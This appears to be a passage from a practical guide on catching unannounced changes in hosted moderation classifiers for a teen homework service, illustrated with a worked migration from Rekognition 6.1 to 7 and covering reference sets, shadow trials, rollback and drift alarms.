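Rare harms are harder to test because the service has few real examples. With only ten test items, the chance of noticing a change that affects 5% of messages is about 40%. Staff can write more examples, but invented messages may be easier to classify than real ones. For child sexual abuse images, the service can't build a test set because possessing them is illegal. It can test only that its requests reach the specialist classifier and that it handles a simulated positive result correctly.

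### A component that checks before it answers

A reference set helps only if somebody acts on the results. Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the evolving ‘intelligent’ web service!*, connected the two by placing a proxy, an intermediate program, between the application and an image-labelling service. It works like this:

1. The developer uploads a set of labelled images from the application's own field and sets limits on acceptable change. These include how far a confidence score may move, how many labels may appear or disappear, and which labels must always be present.
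2. The proxy sends the images to the service, stores the results and gives the application a token that represents this behaviour.
3. The application includes the token in every request. If it matches the proxy's current token, the proxy forwards the request as usual.
4. On a schedule, such as once a day, the proxy sends the images again. If the results have changed beyond the limits, it creates a new token.
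5. The application's next request still carries the old token, so the proxy rejects it with an HTTP 412 error and gives the reason.

For a milder response than an error, the developer can have the proxy send a warning and still return the labels, or just log the change.

Cummaudo and colleagues tested the design on one unnamed commercial service, using the 6,680 images from their earlier study. They compared the service's responses from November 2018 and March 2019, which differed for 331 images (about 5%). For those images, the proxy reported 1,054 substantial changes in confidence and 2,461 substantial label changes (1,334 labels added and 1,127 dropped).

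Some changes counted as "substantial" were small, because the limit for a change in confidence was only 0.01. For one photograph, the score for "sheep" rose from 0.962 to 0.982 and the proxy returned an error, though few applications would need to stop for that. A photograph of an iguana lost the label "fauna", which Cummaudo and colleagues had required for every animal. A rule that depended on that label would have stopped working without raising an error.

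The test shows that the proxy can report changes in images already known to have changed, but not how often it would interrupt a working application unnecessarily or whether it would prevent harm. Cummaudo and colleagues did not try it with developers or in a live product. They also acknowledge that the proxy takes work to build, and that frequent checks cost more while infrequent ones leave users exposed for longer.

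Rejecting every request seems too drastic for moderation. If the homework service treated the 412 error like an outage and failed open, one shifted score would turn off all its moderation. The service could use warnings for most changes and reserve errors for a missing required category, then hold only content that depends on that category.

### Trials, gradual release and rollback

When a provider releases a new version before retiring the old one, the integrator can send live traffic to both. The application acts on the old version's results and stores the new version's results for comparison. The trial should last at least a week, since students write about different things at weekends.

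Suppose the homework service sends 140,000 messages to both versions in a week, and the versions disagree on 700. Reading all 700 at three minutes each would take 35 hours. Reviewers could instead read every disagreement about self-harm and a random sample of the rest. If they find a student in danger whom only the new version flagged, they should help immediately, even though that version is only on trial. The service also needs to check that its privacy terms allow it to send a second copy of students' messages, especially if the new classifier belongs to another company.

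Next, the service can let the new version make decisions for 5% of students, then 25%, then everyone. It should select by account rather than by message, so that a student doesn't get different treatment from one message to the next. This stage is good at exposing common faults, such as a crisis message that doesn't display, but poor at exposing problems with rare harms. If a category normally flags ten messages a day, 5% of students would produce about 3.5 cases in a week. That is too few for staff to notice if the new version missed half of them, though they might notice if it missed them all.

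Before the release, the team should practise rollback, which means returning to the previous version and its rules, and decide which results would trigger it. With a hosted classifier, rollback may be impossible once the provider removes the old model. Restoring only the old rules could make matters worse, because they match the old category names. In that case, the service needs a simple emergency rule for the new version, such as holding any item that receives any harm label.

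### Alarms in daily use

Scheduled tests can't detect a new category until the next run, so the live application needs its own alerts.

| Alarm | Who receives it | What the application does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown category | The engineer on duty and the person responsible for moderation rules | Holds the message and shows the general notice with helpline numbers |
| Overall flag with no recognised category | The same people, and the reviewers | The same |
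| A category that falls silent | The engineer on duty | Sends that category's reference items; if they fail too, uses a backup rule or classifier |

The first two alarms overlap, but the service needs both, because only the second can go off if the client library discards the new category name, and only the first can if the message also belongs to a known category. Rekognition has no overall flag, so the second alarm should instead go off when a response contains labels but none on the service's list.

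Holding unknown items follows the cost rule described earlier, and whoever is responsible for moderation can relax the hold after reading the provider's definition. The program should send one alert per new category, with a running count, because hundreds of identical alerts would make the next problem easy to miss. Alerts should go to a duty rota rather than one person's inbox.

A silent category is harder to recognise because zero is sometimes normal. If a category fires 100 times a day, it averages 4.17 times an hour. If cases arrive independently and at a steady rate, the probability of an hour with none is:

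e^−4.17 ≈ 1.6%

At that probability, a program that checks every hour would raise a false alarm about every two or three days. The probability for two hours is about 0.02%, so checking in two-hour blocks would raise roughly one false alarm a year.

Cases involving teenagers' homework are unlikely to arrive at a steady rate. If 90 of the 100 cases arrive between 4 and 10 p.m. and the other ten are spread over the remaining 18 hours, an hour with no cases is almost impossible in the evening but has a 57% probability at other times. The alarm should compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks and allow for school holidays. Cases also come in clusters, for example after an incident at a school, which makes long gaps more common than the formula predicts.

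Waiting to notice that a category has stopped firing is too slow for rare harms. If a category normally fires twice a week, it takes 16 days without a case before the probability of a gap that long occurring by chance falls to 1%. Sending the provider a known example of the harm every day would reveal a complete failure within a day.

A category can also lose half its cases without dropping to zero. *Using sequential drift detection to test the API economy* (2021) applies a statistical test to the mix of categories as observations arrive, and identifies categories that have become much rarer or more common than expected. The test limits false alarms however often someone checks the results, whereas ordinary tests produce more of them with repeated checking. It can't determine whether the users or the classifier changed, so an alarm should trigger a run of the reference set.

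The more things a team monitors, the higher its alarm threshold should be. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 language model endpoints for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, it reported a change only if the measurement was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and also exceeded a fixed minimum. The homework service monitors only a few categories and can check doubtful results, so it should use a much lower threshold.

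### A worked migration from Rekognition 6.1 to 7

Suppose the homework service had accepted short videos of science experiments in 2024 and moderated them with Rekognition. These would have been its rules:

| Action | Labels in version 6.1 | Labels in version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Block | "Explicit Nudity" | "Explicit" |
| Crisis message | "Self Injury", "Hanging" | "Self-Harm" |
| Human review | "Violence", "Visually Disturbing" | "Violence", "Visually Disturbing" |

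Renaming the label in the crisis rule isn't enough, because AWS merges "Hanging" and the old "Corpses" label into one "Corpses" label in version 7. If the rule showed a crisis message for every "Corpses" result, the message would also appear for clips from history documentaries, so the team sends these results to a reviewer instead. Explosions also move to a new parent label, but this makes no difference here because content under either parent goes to review.

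In the following plan, AWS set the dates of 1 February, 30 April, 13 May and 10 June. The rest are invented.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | AWS announces the new labels for images; the team lists every place that uses the old names | The list covers code, dashboards, saved searches and outside services |
| 11 March | Engineers install AWS's private client library for version 7 and write the new rules | The format test finds every label that has a rule |
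| 18 March | They run the reference set through both versions and reset the thresholds | No group loses more than five points of recall |
| 1 April | They send each live video to both versions and act on 6.1 | Reviewers find no serious pattern in the disagreements |
| 15 April | Version 7 decides for 5% of students, and for 25% a week later | No alarms, and rollback works in a rehearsal |
| 29 April | The team requests an extension, one day before the deadline | AWS confirms it |
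| 13 May | Version 7 decides for everyone, while the account stays on 6.1 as a fallback | Two weeks without a serious fault |
| 10 June | The extension ends and AWS moves the account | Every response reports version 7 |
| 10 July | Engineers delete the 6.1 rules | 30 days without a 6.1 response |

The team requests the extension even though the new rules seem ready, to keep rollback possible for four more weeks. Until July, the program chooses its rules by the version in each response, so it doesn't depend on the exact date of the switch. Afterwards, the team should check every account separately. A customer who still saw version 6.1 was advised on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, to open a support case.

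The reference set contains only 12 clips of self-harm, because such videos are rare and distressing to collect, and the team can't gather enough more in time. If version 7 got 5% of these cases wrong, the team would have only a 46% chance of seeing even one error in 12 clips. The team therefore shows the general helpline notice for anything labelled "Graphic Violence" until reviewers have seen more cases. This will confuse some students whose videos have nothing to do with self-harm, such as a recording of an explosion in a chemistry class.

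The search for old names should include settings at companies that pass on Rekognition's results. Cloudinary, which stores and processes images, lets customers set thresholds by category name or ignore a category. Its *Amazon Rekognition AI Moderation* still lists the ten top-level categories of version 6.1. If Cloudinary receives version 7 labels, a setting that ignores "Revealing Clothes" may no longer match anything, and Cloudinary could start rejecting images that the customer meant to allow. Customers should ask Cloudinary which version it uses.

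Custom models also need retesting. AWS lets customers train an adapter, which adjusts the moderation model to their own images. An integrator who turned on automatic retraining would get a new adapter whenever the main model changed, so both would be new at the same time.

The engineers should keep the 6.1 crosswalk after they delete the rules, because staff will still need it to read old records.

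### What a small team can afford

These invented estimates suit a service with one or two engineers and three kinds of harm to track:

| Step | Time to set up | Continuing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Format test and unknown-category alarm | 1 day | Almost none |
| Reference set of 180 items | 4 days | Half a day a month, plus any API fees |
| Trial on live traffic | 3 days | Double the classifier fees during the trial, plus reviewers' time |
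| Gradual release and rollback | 3 days | One day for each change |
| Proxy like that of Cummaudo and colleagues | 10 days | One day a month |

A team that can use only two of these methods should choose the first two. The format test catches changed category names, and the reference set catches many changes in how the provider applies a category whose name stays the same. One daily script can do both, because the response to each reference item also shows which categories the provider returns. A trial on live traffic gives better evidence about a new version, but many providers change their models without letting customers try the new version first.

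The team can also start with 20 items per harm instead of 60. It would then have only a 64% chance of noticing a change that affected 5% of cases, but a 99% chance of noticing one that affected 20%. If the provider renamed the category, all 20 items would fail on the first day.
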